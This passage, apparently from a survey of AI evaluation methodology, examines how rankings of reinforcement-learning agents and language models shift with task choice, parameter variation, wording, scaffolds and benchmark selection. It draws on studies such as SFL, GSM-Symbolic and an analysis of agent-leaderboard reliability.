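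The team tested AdA on 1,000 held-out tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. They also trained a copy of AdA further on the test tasks themselves. To score an agent on a task, they divided its reward by the highest last-trial reward the copy reached on that task. An agent that beats the copy therefore scores above 1. If the copy earns only 20 of 100 possible points, for example, an agent that earns 60 scores 3. A few such scores could inflate a mean, but they hardly affect the 20th percentile, which the team usually reported.

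With more trials, AdA improved on over 80% of the held-out tasks, which came from the same generator as its training tasks. The team also wrote 58 tasks by hand, 30 for one player and 28 for two, to cover situations that people find intuitive.

The team also tested 100 people on the 30 single-player tasks, after they had practised on 23 other tasks. Both AdA and the people did better with more trials. Because the people had reported lag in the game, the team also plotted each group's scores divided by that group's own maximum. This plot shows how quickly each group improved, but not which one scored higher.

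Whether AdA or people did better depended on the task. People solved a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that requires using one object as a tool to move another. AdA solved some that people could not, probably because they required precise control. Using an object as a tool is extremely rare in the generated tasks, so AdA's failure would barely lower its score on the 1,000 held-out tasks, but the same task counts for one thirtieth of the score on the hand-made set.

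The number of trials is also part of the test, much as episode length was for MC-AIXI. The team compared two methods of estimating which tasks AdA could learn most from. The two methods produced equally good agents when the test allowed 13 trials, but one method's agent was weaker when the test allowed only one.

### Larger networks and simpler worlds

One AdA experiment compared networks of different sizes on two task distributions, each with 50,000 games. The first combined the games with 4,000 world layouts, and the second with a single empty room and 5,000 different starting positions for the objects. With many layouts, performance kept improving as the network's main component grew to 75 million parameters, the largest size in this comparison. Performance in the empty room began to fall once that component exceeded 42 million parameters.

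A researcher who had used only the empty room would have concluded that making networks larger than this size was a mistake. However, the Adaptive Agents Team trained and tested each network within a single distribution, so the experiment shows that the best size depended on the whole setting, not just the test. The two groups of networks also began training by imitating different earlier agents, called teachers. The team acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of the teachers from that of the worlds.

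### Choosing levels to train on

XLand's filter is an example of a curriculum method, which selects training levels according to what the agent can currently do. Jiang (2023) argues in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* that sampling levels at random instead requires arbitrary assumptions about the distribution, and that useful levels can become harder to find as the space grows. In a car racing game, for instance, random generation produces tracks with few sharp turns. A curriculum that picks the hardest of these tracks gives the agent training closer to real tracks such as the Nürburgring.

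Many of these methods try to choose levels with high regret, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. The best possible return is usually unknown, so the methods estimate regret from the agent's predictions of its own reward. Prioritised level replay (PLR) stores levels with high estimates and trains the agent on them repeatedly. ACCEL also makes small random changes to the stored levels.

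*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) found these estimates unreliable. Its experiments were mainly in JaxNav, where a robot uses distance readings from a simulated laser scanner to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The estimates tended to rise with the agent's success rate, so PLR and ACCEL mostly chose levels the agent could already solve.

Their own method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), rates each level by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. This value is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. In JaxNav, SFL tests the agent on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 100 with the highest values, trains on them for a while, and then draws new ones. The selected levels averaged 0.22, compared with 0.01 for random levels and 0.01 to 0.02 for levels chosen by PLR and ACCEL.

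### Judging agents by their worst levels

Rutherford and colleagues also wanted a better way to compare the trained agents. Researchers usually test curriculum methods on a small set of hand-designed levels, which they consider arbitrary. They used *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure from finance, which here means the average score on the worst share $\alpha$ of levels. If $s_{(1)} \le s_{(2)} \le \dots \le s_{(N)}$ are an agent's success rates on $N$ levels, in order from worst to best, then

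$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha N} \sum_{i=1}^{\alpha N} s_{(i)}.$$

At $\alpha = 100\%$ this is the ordinary mean.

Ranking two agents by CVaR can reverse their order by mean score. Suppose that on a test of 100 levels, agent A always solves 95 and never solves the other 5, while agent B solves every level 90% of the time. A's mean is 0.95 and B's is 0.90. A's worst 10% consists of five failures and five successes, so its CVaR at 10% is 0.50, while B's is still 0.90. The two agents tie at $\alpha = 50\%$, with B ahead at every smaller value and A ahead at every larger one.

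CVaR can also be written in terms of the test distribution:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(A) = \min_{\nu} S_\nu(A), \qquad \nu(\theta) \le \frac{\mu(\theta)}{\alpha} \text{ for every } \theta.$$

A's CVaR of 0.50 is its lowest possible score if an evaluator may multiply the weight of any level by up to $1/\alpha$, which is ten when $\alpha$ is 10%. A higher CVaR doesn't guarantee a higher score on a given mix of levels, because each agent's minimum comes from its own worst mix. In the example, B has the higher CVaR, but A scores higher on 95 of the 100 levels and under the original weights.

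Rutherford and colleagues sampled 10,000 levels and ran each agent ten times on every level to find where it did worst. They excluded levels where no route led to the goal. If 5% of levels were impossible, every agent would have a CVaR of 0 at any $\alpha$ up to 5%.

They then ran the agents again on the selected levels and counted only the new attempts, so that bad luck in the first attempts would not be mistaken for weakness. If B has a true success rate of 0.90 on every level and makes ten attempts at each, its average success rate on the 10% of levels with its worst results will be about 0.72. New attempts remove this bias, but for agents with uneven abilities they leave a smaller one that overestimates success on the hardest levels, because the agent was just unlucky on some of the selected levels and some of its hardest levels may not have been selected.

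### What the worst levels revealed

On single-robot JaxNav, all the methods had similar success rates across the whole distribution, but SFL did better than random sampling, PLR and ACCEL on the worst $\alpha$% of levels, for a wide range of $\alpha$. This advantage barely affected the mean because every method solved the vast majority of levels. A difference of 30 percentage points on the worst 1% of levels changes the mean by only 0.3 points.

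Rutherford and colleagues also compared SFL with each rival method on individual levels. Where the results differed, SFL usually did better, but not always.

Whether a curriculum beat random sampling depended on the task space. With AdA, both PLR and a filter like XLand's produced much better agents than uniform sampling did. In a version of JaxNav with four robots, PLR and ACCEL did no better than random sampling, while SFL clearly beat all three. SFL and ACCEL had equal computing time in the single-robot comparison, but with four robots Rutherford and colleagues gave every method the same number of training updates, which gave SFL more computing time. On one type of graphics card, a run took about 25 hours for SFL and 18 for ACCEL.

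In Minigrid, a simpler maze environment, SFL's advantage depended on the test mazes. On the hand-designed mazes, most methods did about equally well. On the worst of 10,000 random mazes with up to 60 walls, SFL was well ahead. When Rutherford and colleagues repeated the test with at most 30 walls, all the methods scored about the same, and variants of PLR and ACCEL that train only on selected levels did slightly better than SFL on the worst mazes. In JaxNav, SFL kept its lead even when they halved the maximum density of obstacles. Rutherford and colleagues attribute the difference to steering, which remains difficult in JaxNav even with few obstacles, while a Minigrid maze with few walls is easy.

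SFL was also tested on XLand-MiniGrid, which adapts XLand's system of goals and rules to a flat grid and offers 3 million ready-made tasks. SFL beat both PLR and random sampling there, in average return and on the worst tasks.

Two alternatives to SFL's formula for rating levels, $p(1-p)$, ranked in opposite orders in the two task spaces. In JaxNav, a formula that favours levels the agent almost never solves did about as well as $p(1-p)$, while one that favours levels the agent nearly always solves did much worse. In XLand-MiniGrid, the formula favouring rarely solved levels did poorly, and the one favouring usually solved levels came closest to $p(1-p)$ of all the alternatives.

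## Experiments that vary the parameters of a single task

XLand's tasks differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference changed a ranking. A more controlled design keeps a single task and varies a few of its parameters, such as the mass of a pendulum or the numbers in a school mathematics problem. Researchers then compare how the agents rank on the usual version of the task with how they rank across the full range of versions. The agents are learning algorithms in the first experiments below, which use control tasks, and language models in the later ones.

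### An advantage that one environment can't show

Whiteson and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind to accompany their 2011 definitions. They tested an adaptive version of tile coding, a method that divides the range of each observation (a car's position, for example) into tiles and learns values for them. The designer normally has to set the range in advance, and if it is too wide, the tiles are too coarse to be useful. The adaptive version spreads its tiles over the range observed so far. When an observation falls outside that range, the method transfers what it has learned to a new, wider set of tiles.

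An agent's ability to learn the range of its observations is no use in a single environment, because the designer can run the simulator a few times, note the range and write it into the program. So Whiteson and colleagues sampled variations of three classic tasks (Mountain Car, Acrobot and Puddle World). Each sampled environment had its own noise level, scaling and distortion of the observations, and either fixed or random starting positions.

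The experiments compared the adaptive agent with a baseline, which used one fixed range wide enough for every environment, and a "cheater", which knew the exact range of each. They tried 3,024 configurations of each agent on 25 tuning environments and ran each agent's best on 100 new ones. The adaptive agent did significantly better than the baseline in all three exercises and roughly matched the cheater.

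Whiteson and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the set-up to favour the adaptive agent. The experiment therefore shows that a family of environments can reveal an advantage that a single one hides, but not how often adapting helps in real problems. When they pooled the three exercises, the ranking also depended on how they summarised the scores. The adaptive configuration with the highest average reward lost to another configuration significantly more often than it won when they compared the two in each environment.

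### Traffic signals in Salt Lake City

In *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues (2022) applied the design to a practical problem, controlling the traffic lights at an intersection. They took six controllers from an existing benchmark. Four of them learn: IDQN, IPPO, MPLight and a variant of MPLight with more sensor data. The two simple ones are a fixed-time controller, which repeats a preset cycle that the researchers tuned, and Max Pressure, which chooses the next green light by a rule based on traffic pressure.

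A controller's score is its average delay per vehicle divided by that of an untuned fixed-time controller, so lower is better and a score above 1 is worse than the untuned controller. The researchers ran all six controllers at a single intersection in Ingolstadt, Germany, which is the usual kind of test. IPPO scored 0.84 there and looked like one of the good methods.

They then built a family of intersections from maps and traffic counts for Salt Lake City. Six features describe each intersection: the number of lanes, their length, the speed limit, the flow of vehicles, and the numbers of left-turn and right-turn lanes. The family has 164 unique intersections, weighted by how often each occurs in the area. (The appendix gives a total of 345, presumably because some intersections share the same features.)

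Across this family, IPPO scored 1.7, the worst of the six methods, and both simple controllers beat all four learning ones. The learning methods' scores also varied much more between intersections than the simple controllers' did.

The researchers trained a new agent for every intersection, so the poor averages must come from training that went badly at many intersections, not from moving a trained controller to unfamiliar roads. In smaller experiments with a simulated drone, a pendulum and a swimming robot, the same algorithm learned some versions of a task and failed on others. For instance, PPO got stuck in two of five versions of the drone's obstacle course, repeatedly crashing into the same obstacle.

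Jayawardana and colleagues suggest that designers may fit the reward function to the usual version of a task. The pendulum's reward, for example, penalizes large forces. A penalty that works well for a light pendulum may discourage the force needed to swing up a heavy one.

They warn against reading the traffic results as evidence against learning methods for traffic signals. Better tuning at each intersection might change the ranking again. The comparison also changes both the number of intersections, from one to many, and the city, from Ingolstadt to Salt Lake City. It mainly shows that IPPO's score at one intersection predicted its score across a city very poorly.

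### Three standard control tasks

The same researchers repeated the comparison on three popular tasks. In cartpole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart; in pendulum, it swings a pendulum upright; and in half-cheetah, it makes a two-dimensional robot run. They trained each algorithm separately on every version of each task and weighted all versions equally.

| Task | Versions | Order on the usual version | Order across the family |
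|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 576 | PPO, TRPO, DQN and ARS tie | PPO, TRPO, DQN, ARS |
| Pendulum | 180 | TRPO first | SAC first |
| Half-cheetah | 120 | SAC, TRPO, PPO, TD3 | SAC, TRPO, TD3, PPO |

Varying the parameters affects the ranking of the four algorithms differently in each of the three tasks. All four get a perfect score on the standard cartpole, so the varied versions break a tie without reversing any order. PPO solved 61% of these versions perfectly and TRPO 56%, while all four algorithms failed on nearly 17%. In pendulum, varying the parameters changes which algorithm ranks first. In half-cheetah, it only swaps the bottom two, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.67 with the standard ranking.

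Ranking agents across a family of task versions isn't necessarily a better guide than ranking them on the usual version. The Salt Lake City weights describe real roads, but the cartpole family is a grid of values that someone chose. A third of its versions have a gravity of 0.1, about 1% of Earth's, and another third have twice Earth's gravity.

When Jayawardana and colleagues gave the 576 versions five different sets of random weights, PPO came first under one set and last, far behind TRPO, under another. The weights must have been very uneven, though they don't describe how uneven, because if each version's weight were an independent random number between 0 and 1, the gap between two algorithms would typically move by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

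The same study also imitated the usual practice of testing algorithms on a suite of tasks with one version of each. It ranked four algorithms on every combination of versions of pendulum, half-cheetah and continuous Mountain Car.

| Algorithm | Rank on the usual versions | Combinations where it came first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1 | 43% | 1.96 |
| TRPO | 2 | 26% | 2.41 |
| PPO | 3 | 19% | 2.57 |
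| TD3 | 4 | 12% | 3.07 |

The last column, calculated from their results, gives the same order as the usual versions do, so the standard choice was typical in this case. But SAC did not come first in 57% of the combinations, so a researcher who picked versions arbitrarily would more likely than not have named a different winner.

### How many versions are enough

Training an algorithm on every version is expensive, so Jayawardana and colleagues tested three ways of estimating the full score from fewer versions:

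- Draw versions at random according to their weights, allowing repeats, and average the scores.
- Draw them without repeats, and weight each score by the version's share of the family.
- Group similar versions by their parameters, test one version from each group, and give it the whole group's weight.

Grouping was the most dependable method. For traffic signals, its estimates were reasonably accurate once the sample reached half the family, but that still means training each algorithm about 82 times. Drawing with repeats gave noisy estimates in every task. Drawing without repeats worked well for the three control tasks but poorly for traffic signals.

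Double weighting is a likely reason for this last failure. As the paper describes the method, common intersections are more likely to be sampled, and their scores also get more weight. Suppose a family has equal numbers of common and rare intersections, and each common one has four times the weight of a rare one. Common intersections should account for 80% of the score. They already make up about 80% of a small sample drawn this way, and the second weighting raises their share of the score to about 94%. In the control tasks every version had the same weight, so the second weighting did no harm.

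The researchers' further tests fit this explanation. Drawing without repeats made the controllers look too good when the intersections with the longest waits had low weights, and too bad when those intersections had high weights.

These tests measured the error in each algorithm's score, not in their ranking. Ranking the algorithms may take fewer versions of the task if they all train on the same ones, just as comparisons in the AIQ test are more precise when all agents are tested on the same programs.

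### School mathematics from templates

Varying a task takes much less work with language models, because the model is already trained and only has to answer each new version. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, into templates. A template replaces the names and numbers with variables and includes rules that keep the problem sensible, such as requiring a whole-number answer. They generated 50 versions of each question, which made 50 tests of 100 questions each.

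All but one of the 25 models in the study scored lower on average on the generated questions than on the original ones. The exception was Llama 3 8B, whose published scores are hard to interpret because its base and fine-tuned versions share the same figures on several tests. Four other pairs of models have the same problem. Excluding all five pairs leaves 15 models. Their scores fell by between 0.3 and 14.6 points from the full GSM8K test to the generated questions, but their ranking did not change (Kendall's tau, calculated from the published scores, is 1).

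Part of the reason is that the models' scores differed so widely, from about 40% to 95% on the original test. The ranking was less reliable for models with similar scores. Phi-3-small averaged 83.7% on the generated questions and Phi-3-medium 82.5%, but each model's score had a standard deviation of nearly 3 points across the 50 tests. If these variations were independent, Phi-3-medium would score higher on almost four tests in ten.

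Changing the structure of the questions affected the models' ranking more. Mirzadeh and colleagues added one or two clauses to some problems. For example, a problem about a phone call whose price drops after 10 minutes might add a further drop after 25 minutes, and then a discount on large bills. In another set, they added a statement that sounds relevant but isn't. In one problem, five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average, and many models subtracted those five from the total.

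| Model | GSM8K | New names and numbers | One extra clause | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.2 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 95.1 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 94.9 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

The order of the top three models reverses when the problems get an extra clause. Their GSM8K scores hardly distinguished them, since they were within 0.3 points of one another and each has a standard error of about 0.6. As with cartpole, the usual test was too easy to rank the best agents. Across all 15 models, however, tau is still 0.90 with two extra clauses and 0.81 with the irrelevant statement.

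These models are now old, and the study is better known for its claim that they matched patterns instead of reasoning. Critics replied that the drops from the original questions to the generated ones weren't significant if the statistical test allows for chance in both sets. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this follows from the critics' assumptions, but they prefer their own. The dispute affects the order of the models much less than the size of the drops.

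### New numbers in nine languages

A later study, *MGSM-Pro* (Xu, Uemura and colleagues, 2026), found a larger change in how models ranked. The researchers made templates from 248 questions in MGSM, a multilingual set of school mathematics problems, and generated five versions of each question in nine languages, including English, Chinese, Igbo and Twi. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from third place to seventh when they averaged scores over several versions. The table shows the main results for the ten models, averaged over all nine languages.

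| Model | Original questions | New numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 90.2 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.4 | 72.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 83.9 | 76.5 |
| GPT-5 | 81.5 | 75.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 80.6 | 74.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 80.2 | 74.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 79.1 | 74.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.6 | 59.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 58.9 | 55.6 |

Of the 45 pairs of models, seven change order and one becomes a tie, so tau is 0.67. Gemini 2.5 Flash is in five of the seven reversed pairs, and without it tau would be 0.86. Its score fell by 11 to 14 points in each of the nine languages, so a few bad translations can't explain the drop. Gemini 3.0 Pro easily kept first place.

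The new numbers seem to have caused the changes in ranking. When Xu and colleagues left the numbers alone but changed the names and added an irrelevant sentence, the top four models kept their order, and the only reversals were among three models that had started within about a point of one another. Some models may have seen the original questions in training, or they may have made more arithmetic mistakes with the new numbers.

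The test settings may also have contributed. Xu and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning wherever they could. It couldn't be switched off in GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Pro and GPT-OSS, so they ran on their lowest reasoning setting and lost only 4 to 6 points. The other models lost between 3 and 14. The models might rank differently with extended reasoning on.

The mix of languages also affects which model leads, even on the original questions. Claude 4 Sonnet leads Gemini 2.5 Flash by 1.9 points across the four languages with the most training data (English, Chinese, French and Japanese) but trails by 4.3 points across the other five. Gemini leads overall because those five languages make up 56% of the test. If they made up about 31%, the two models would tie.

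Xu and colleagues recommend using at least five versions of every question. But according to *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), they haven't released their templates or the code that generates the questions, so other evaluators can't generate new ones. The original English templates are public, and *LPDS* (2026) uses them to make problems harder by changing the values but not the logic.

### A hundred generators with two settings

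Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) went beyond templates in *REASONING GYM*, a library of more than 100 programs that each generate a family of problems. The tasks include factorising numbers, finding routes through a grid and solving puzzles. Each program has parameters that control difficulty. For example, the route task uses grids with 5 to 8 rows on the easy setting and 25 to 50 on the hard setting.

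On the hard settings, three models trained for reasoning scored highest: o3-mini (63.5%), DeepSeek-R1 (59.5%) and Grok 3 Mini (55.1%). Llama 4 Maverick scored 41.5%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40.3% and Gemma 3 27B 20.3%. The best reasoning models also outscored the leading general-purpose ones on the easy settings, so the change in difficulty did not affect which group ranked higher.

The order within a group is less certain, because the models didn't lose the same amount. Between the easy and hard settings, o3-mini's score fell by 33.1 points in geometry and DeepSeek-R1's by only 11.8. R1 gained 21.3 points on o3-mini, so it would overtake o3-mini on the hard problems if it trailed by less than that on the easy ones. R1 also gained 10.1 points on o3-mini in code, but lost 2.3 in algorithms. Stojanovski and colleagues don't report how well the overall rankings on the easy and hard settings agree.

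The weights of the categories could also affect the result. The code category, where scores fell most, has only 2 generators, while algorithms has 32. Weighting categories equally, rather than generators, would give each code generator about five times as much weight. The labels "easy" and "hard" depend on the designers' choices too. In the library's small Sudoku puzzles, the hard setting leaves fewer cells empty (6 to 10) than the easy one (8 to 12).

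### Changing the wording or the author

Some researchers keep the problem fixed and vary only how they present it. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) tested seven models on questions about images, using 48 equivalent formats for each of five datasets. On two datasets, every model's rank changed with the format. On two others, the leader stayed first while the models below it changed rank, and the fifth had the most stable rankings. Changing the format shouldn't make any question harder, so a reversal in rank reflects how well a model handles the format.

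Average scores can hide some of this sensitivity. If rewording makes a model lose ten correct answers and gain ten others, its score and rank stay the same. *The Wording Effect* (2026) therefore counts every answer that changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, after discarding rewordings that would change the correct answer.

The most drastic change is to have a different author write the whole test. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked several language models to write new tests from summaries of existing benchmarks in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's thoughts. They gave every test-writing model the same targets for topics, difficulty and question types, and had a fixed panel of models answer the questions. They then ranked the test-writing models by the quality of their tests, and some models' ranks changed between versions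 that differed in subject, language or use of images.

Flawed questions are one reason to be careful with generated tests. Zheng and colleagues removed about 11% of the 16,669 generated questions, with the share ranging from 3.5% to 14.1% depending on which model wrote them. Models that wrote more flawed questions also tended to write questions that were worse at separating strong models from weak ones. A generated test can therefore look difficult because its questions are ambiguous or have wrong answers, and these flaws, rather than the new mix of problems, may cause a change in the ranking.

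## Statistical studies of language-model agent leaderboards

When a leaderboard publishes every agent's result on every task, anyone can test how the choice of tasks affects the rankings by dropping or reweighting tasks, without running new tests. Such studies can cover only the combinations of agents and tasks that someone has already tried, and many are missing from leaderboards for language-model agents. The agents in this section are mostly language models with scaffolds, though some of the evidence comes from image classifiers and other models.

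### The benchmark lottery

*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) averaged models' scores on several well-known benchmarks over different subsets of the tasks and recorded which models ranked highest. SuperGLUE, for example, consists of eight tests of language understanding, and there are 70 ways to choose four of them. Among 55 models, these 70 choices produced six different winners, and almost 60 of the 70 rankings differed in their top three.

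On VTAB, a suite of 19 image tasks, 12 of the 32 models came first on at least one task, and 20 came first on at least one of the 171 possible pairs of tasks. On the Long Range Arena, which compares network designs on long inputs, BigBird came first on all five tasks together but on none of them alone. It won 9 of the 26 task combinations that Dehghani and colleagues list, and six other designs won the other 17.

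The rankings of seven algorithms that learn from recorded play differed across 46 Atari games. On average, the ranking on a single game had a Kendall's tau of about 0.49 with the overall ranking.

Counting how many different models come first as the tasks change can make rankings look less stable than they are. If the top dozen of the 55 models score within a point of one another, almost any change of tasks will put a different one first, but the choice between them hardly matters. The count also doesn't show how often each model won. Weak models stayed weak when the tasks changed. Dehghani and colleagues compared ten designs on a sample of SuperGLUE subsets, and three of them never reached the top five.

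### Variation from models, tasks and scaffolds

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of a ranking would stay the same if the tasks, scaffolds or benchmarks changed. It uses generalizability theory, a statistical method from psychological and educational testing. Exam marks differ because some pupils are stronger, some questions are harder and some examiners are stricter. Examiners change the order of the pupils only if they are stricter with some pupils than with others. In this analysis, the pupils are language models, the questions are tasks and the examiners are scaffolds.

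The data cover 22 benchmarks. Nine come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which a research group at Princeton University runs, and 13 from the Harbor Index, a small collection of hard tasks drawn from many benchmarks. HAL supplies 29,923 of the 30,859 runs, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. The same model at two levels of reasoning effort counts as two models. HAL's benchmarks range from web browsing and airline customer service to reproducing the results of scientific papers. All the main figures come from the nine HAL benchmarks, and the Harbor Index is used only as a check.

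Hardy and colleagues treat the log-odds of solving a task as a sum. Its terms include the overall strength of the model, the easiness of the task and the overall strength of the scaffold. There is also a term for each pairing: a model may suit a particular task or a particular scaffold, and a scaffold may suit a particular task. The analysis estimates how much each term varies. The reliability of a ranking of models on one benchmark is then

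$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{MT}^2}{n_T} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MS}^2}{n_S} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_T\, n_S}}$$

- $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance in the models' overall strength.
- $\sigma_{MT}^2$ measures how much models do better or worse than expected on particular tasks, and $n_T$ is the number of tasks.
- $\sigma_{MS}^2$ measures the same for particular scaffolds, and $n_S$ is the number of scaffolds.
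- $\sigma_e^2$ is the remaining variation, including luck.

Only $\sigma_M^2$ counts as signal. Task difficulty and overall scaffold strength don't appear because they affect every model equally and so don't change the ranking. This holds only if all the models are tested on the same tasks with the same scaffolds.

A reliability of 1 means that the measured order is the order the models would have on average over all tasks and scaffolds of the same kind. If strengths and errors follow normal distributions, about 75% of pairs are in that order at a reliability of 0.5, and 50% at a reliability of 0, which is the rate expected by chance.

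### What more tasks can't fix

Adding tasks shrinks only the terms that contain $n_T$. With unlimited tasks, reliability rises to

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MS}^2/n_S}$$

and stops there. If a scaffold happens to suit one model, it will go on suiting that model on the next thousand tasks, so a longer test just measures the same advantage more precisely.

For example, suppose that $\sigma_M^2$, $\sigma_{MT}^2$ and $\sigma_{MS}^2$ are all 1 and $\sigma_e^2$ is 3.3. Testing every model on 50 tasks with two scaffolds gives a reliability of 0.64. Unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.67. Four scaffolds with 25 tasks each would raise it to 0.76, for the same number of runs.

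The reliability of HAL's nine benchmarks for ranking models ranges from 0.148 to 0.841. Assuming normality, this means that they put between 63% and 87% of pairs of models in the right order. Unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise each benchmark's reliability by at most about 0.10, and only CORE-Bench Hard and SciCode would then exceed 0.75. The least reliable benchmark, Online Mind2Web, already has 300 web-browsing tasks, and unlimited tasks would raise its reliability only to 0.153.

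Reliability is much higher, between 0.935 and 0.994, if each model stays with its scaffold and the evaluator ranks the combinations. A scaffold that suits its model then counts as a strength of the combination, and the only remaining source of error is variation between tasks, which a few dozen or a few hundred tasks can mostly average out. This high reliability helps a customer choosing between finished products for work that resembles the benchmark, but it doesn't help someone find out which model would be better with a different scaffold.

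Hardy and colleagues also estimated how similarly two scaffolds would rank the same models on the same tasks. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the estimates range from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. Scaffolds can also change which tasks an agent solves without changing its total much. Across HAL, there is an 84% probability that scaffolds differ more than models do in which tasks they help to solve.

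The evidence on scaffolds is thin because each benchmark has only two or three of them. On USACO, a set of programming contest problems, HAL has 13 models and 14 combinations of model and scaffold, so it tested just one model with both scaffolds. The 95% interval for Online Mind2Web's estimate of 0.151 runs from 0.004 to 0.577. Even an unlimited number of tasks clearly can't remove the effect of scaffolds, but the size of that effect on a particular benchmark is much less certain.

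### One benchmark or nine

A model may also suit a whole benchmark. One with unusually strong coding skills, for instance, will rank higher on a coding benchmark than on agent tasks in general. To cover this case, Hardy and colleagues fitted all nine benchmarks together. With $n_B$ benchmarks and unlimited tasks on each, the reliability of a general ranking is

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{MB}^2}{n_B} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MS}^2}{n_S} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MBS}^2}{n_B\, n_S}}$$

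where $\sigma_{MB}^2$ measures how much models suit particular benchmarks and $\sigma_{MBS}^2$ how much they suit particular combinations of benchmark and scaffold. More tasks leave all of these terms untouched, while more benchmarks reduce two of them.

Spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raises the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75, and the share of pairs of agents in the right order from about 73% to 83%.

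| Claim | What could have been different | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One model with its scaffold beats another on this benchmark | Tasks | 0.935 to 0.994 |
| One model beats another on this benchmark | Tasks and scaffolds | 0.148 to 0.841 |
| One model beats another on agent tasks in general, judging by one benchmark | Tasks, scaffolds and benchmark | About 0.44 |
| The same, judging by nine benchmarks with as many tasks in total | Tasks, scaffolds and benchmarks | About 0.75 |

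The last two figures imply that about five sixths of the error in a single-benchmark ranking comes from the choice of benchmark. By the same calculation, reliability would be roughly 0.64 with three benchmarks and 0.82 with an unlimited number, if the total number of tasks and the number of scaffolds stayed the same. Most of the benefit of adding benchmarks comes from the first few.

Pooling can also save money. HAL's full set of runs cost more than $47,000. Hardy and colleagues project that about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144. The projection assumes that a new benchmark costs nothing to set up and distinguishes between models about as well as the existing ones. CORE-Bench Hard separates models better than the other eight benchmarks, and removing it increases the uncertainty most.

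Whether to pool results across benchmarks depends on the target distribution. A company that needs an agent for airline customer service should treat a model's particular strength in that work as signal, and pooling would dilute it with results on olympiad programming. The table's last row is relevant only to people who want a general ranking, where "general" means across agent benchmarks like HAL's nine.

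Hardy and colleagues tested their estimates of the models' overall strength against rankings on four other agent benchmarks. Kendall's tau averaged 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a plain average of each model's HAL scores. Only nine of the 54 models ran on every HAL benchmark, so the plain average is too high for models that ran mainly on easy ones. The statistical estimates allow for this, as some voting and game-theoretic rules also try to do. But three of the four comparisons involve only six or seven models, and the 95% interval for the difference between the two methods includes zero in all four.

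Reliability also depends on which models compete. If the leading models are close together, $\sigma_M^2$ is small and reliability is low, even if the benchmark is good. Adding a few very weak models would raise reliability, just as adding a weak baseline raised the agreement between the two tracks of the Procgen contest.

### How well different benchmarks agree

Studies that compare benchmarks directly often use Spearman's correlation, which is the ordinary correlation computed on ranks. It runs from −1 to 1, as Kendall's tau does, but is usually somewhat higher than tau for the same two rankings.

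Benchmarks tend to rank models more similarly when they test similar things. *AgentVQA* (2026) introduces a benchmark of visual tasks for agents, and its model rankings agree only moderately with those of general tests. The correlation is 0.67 with a test of questions about images, 0.59 with a written science test and 0.44 with a test on charts. But its spatial planning section has a correlation of 0.895 with a matching part of an interactive benchmark, based on 12 models.

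According to *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026), Bandel and colleagues compared six varied agent benchmarks in 2026 and found rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.85. They concluded that current agent designs are optimised for particular task distributions and don't generalise robustly. Hardy and colleagues' figure of 0.44 for the reliability of a single benchmark falls within this range. Under their statistical model, it is also the expected correlation between two randomly chosen benchmarks that use separate scaffolds.

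Agent safety benchmarks agree even less. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) ran 12 models on four of them and measured their agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. W was 0.10, while four random rankings would average 0.25. A W of 0.10 corresponds to an average Spearman correlation of about −0.2 between pairs of benchmarks, which is consistent with no relation between them.

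*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) also found that safety benchmarks rank the same models differently, and points out that they measure different behaviour. One tests whether a model recognises unsafe actions in a record, another whether an agent obeys instructions hidden in its data, and a third whether it carries out harmful requests. An agent can be good at recognising danger and still be easy to trick. Differing rankings therefore need not mean that any of the benchmarks is bad, but no single one of them ranks models by overall safety.

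### New scenarios for the same job

Rankings can also change when agents do the same job in new scenarios. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which agents diagnosed faults and planned maintenance for industrial equipment. Every team used the same language model, so the contest compared the software around it. The organisers scored each team on 11 public scenarios and then on 11 hidden ones about kinds of equipment the teams hadn't seen.

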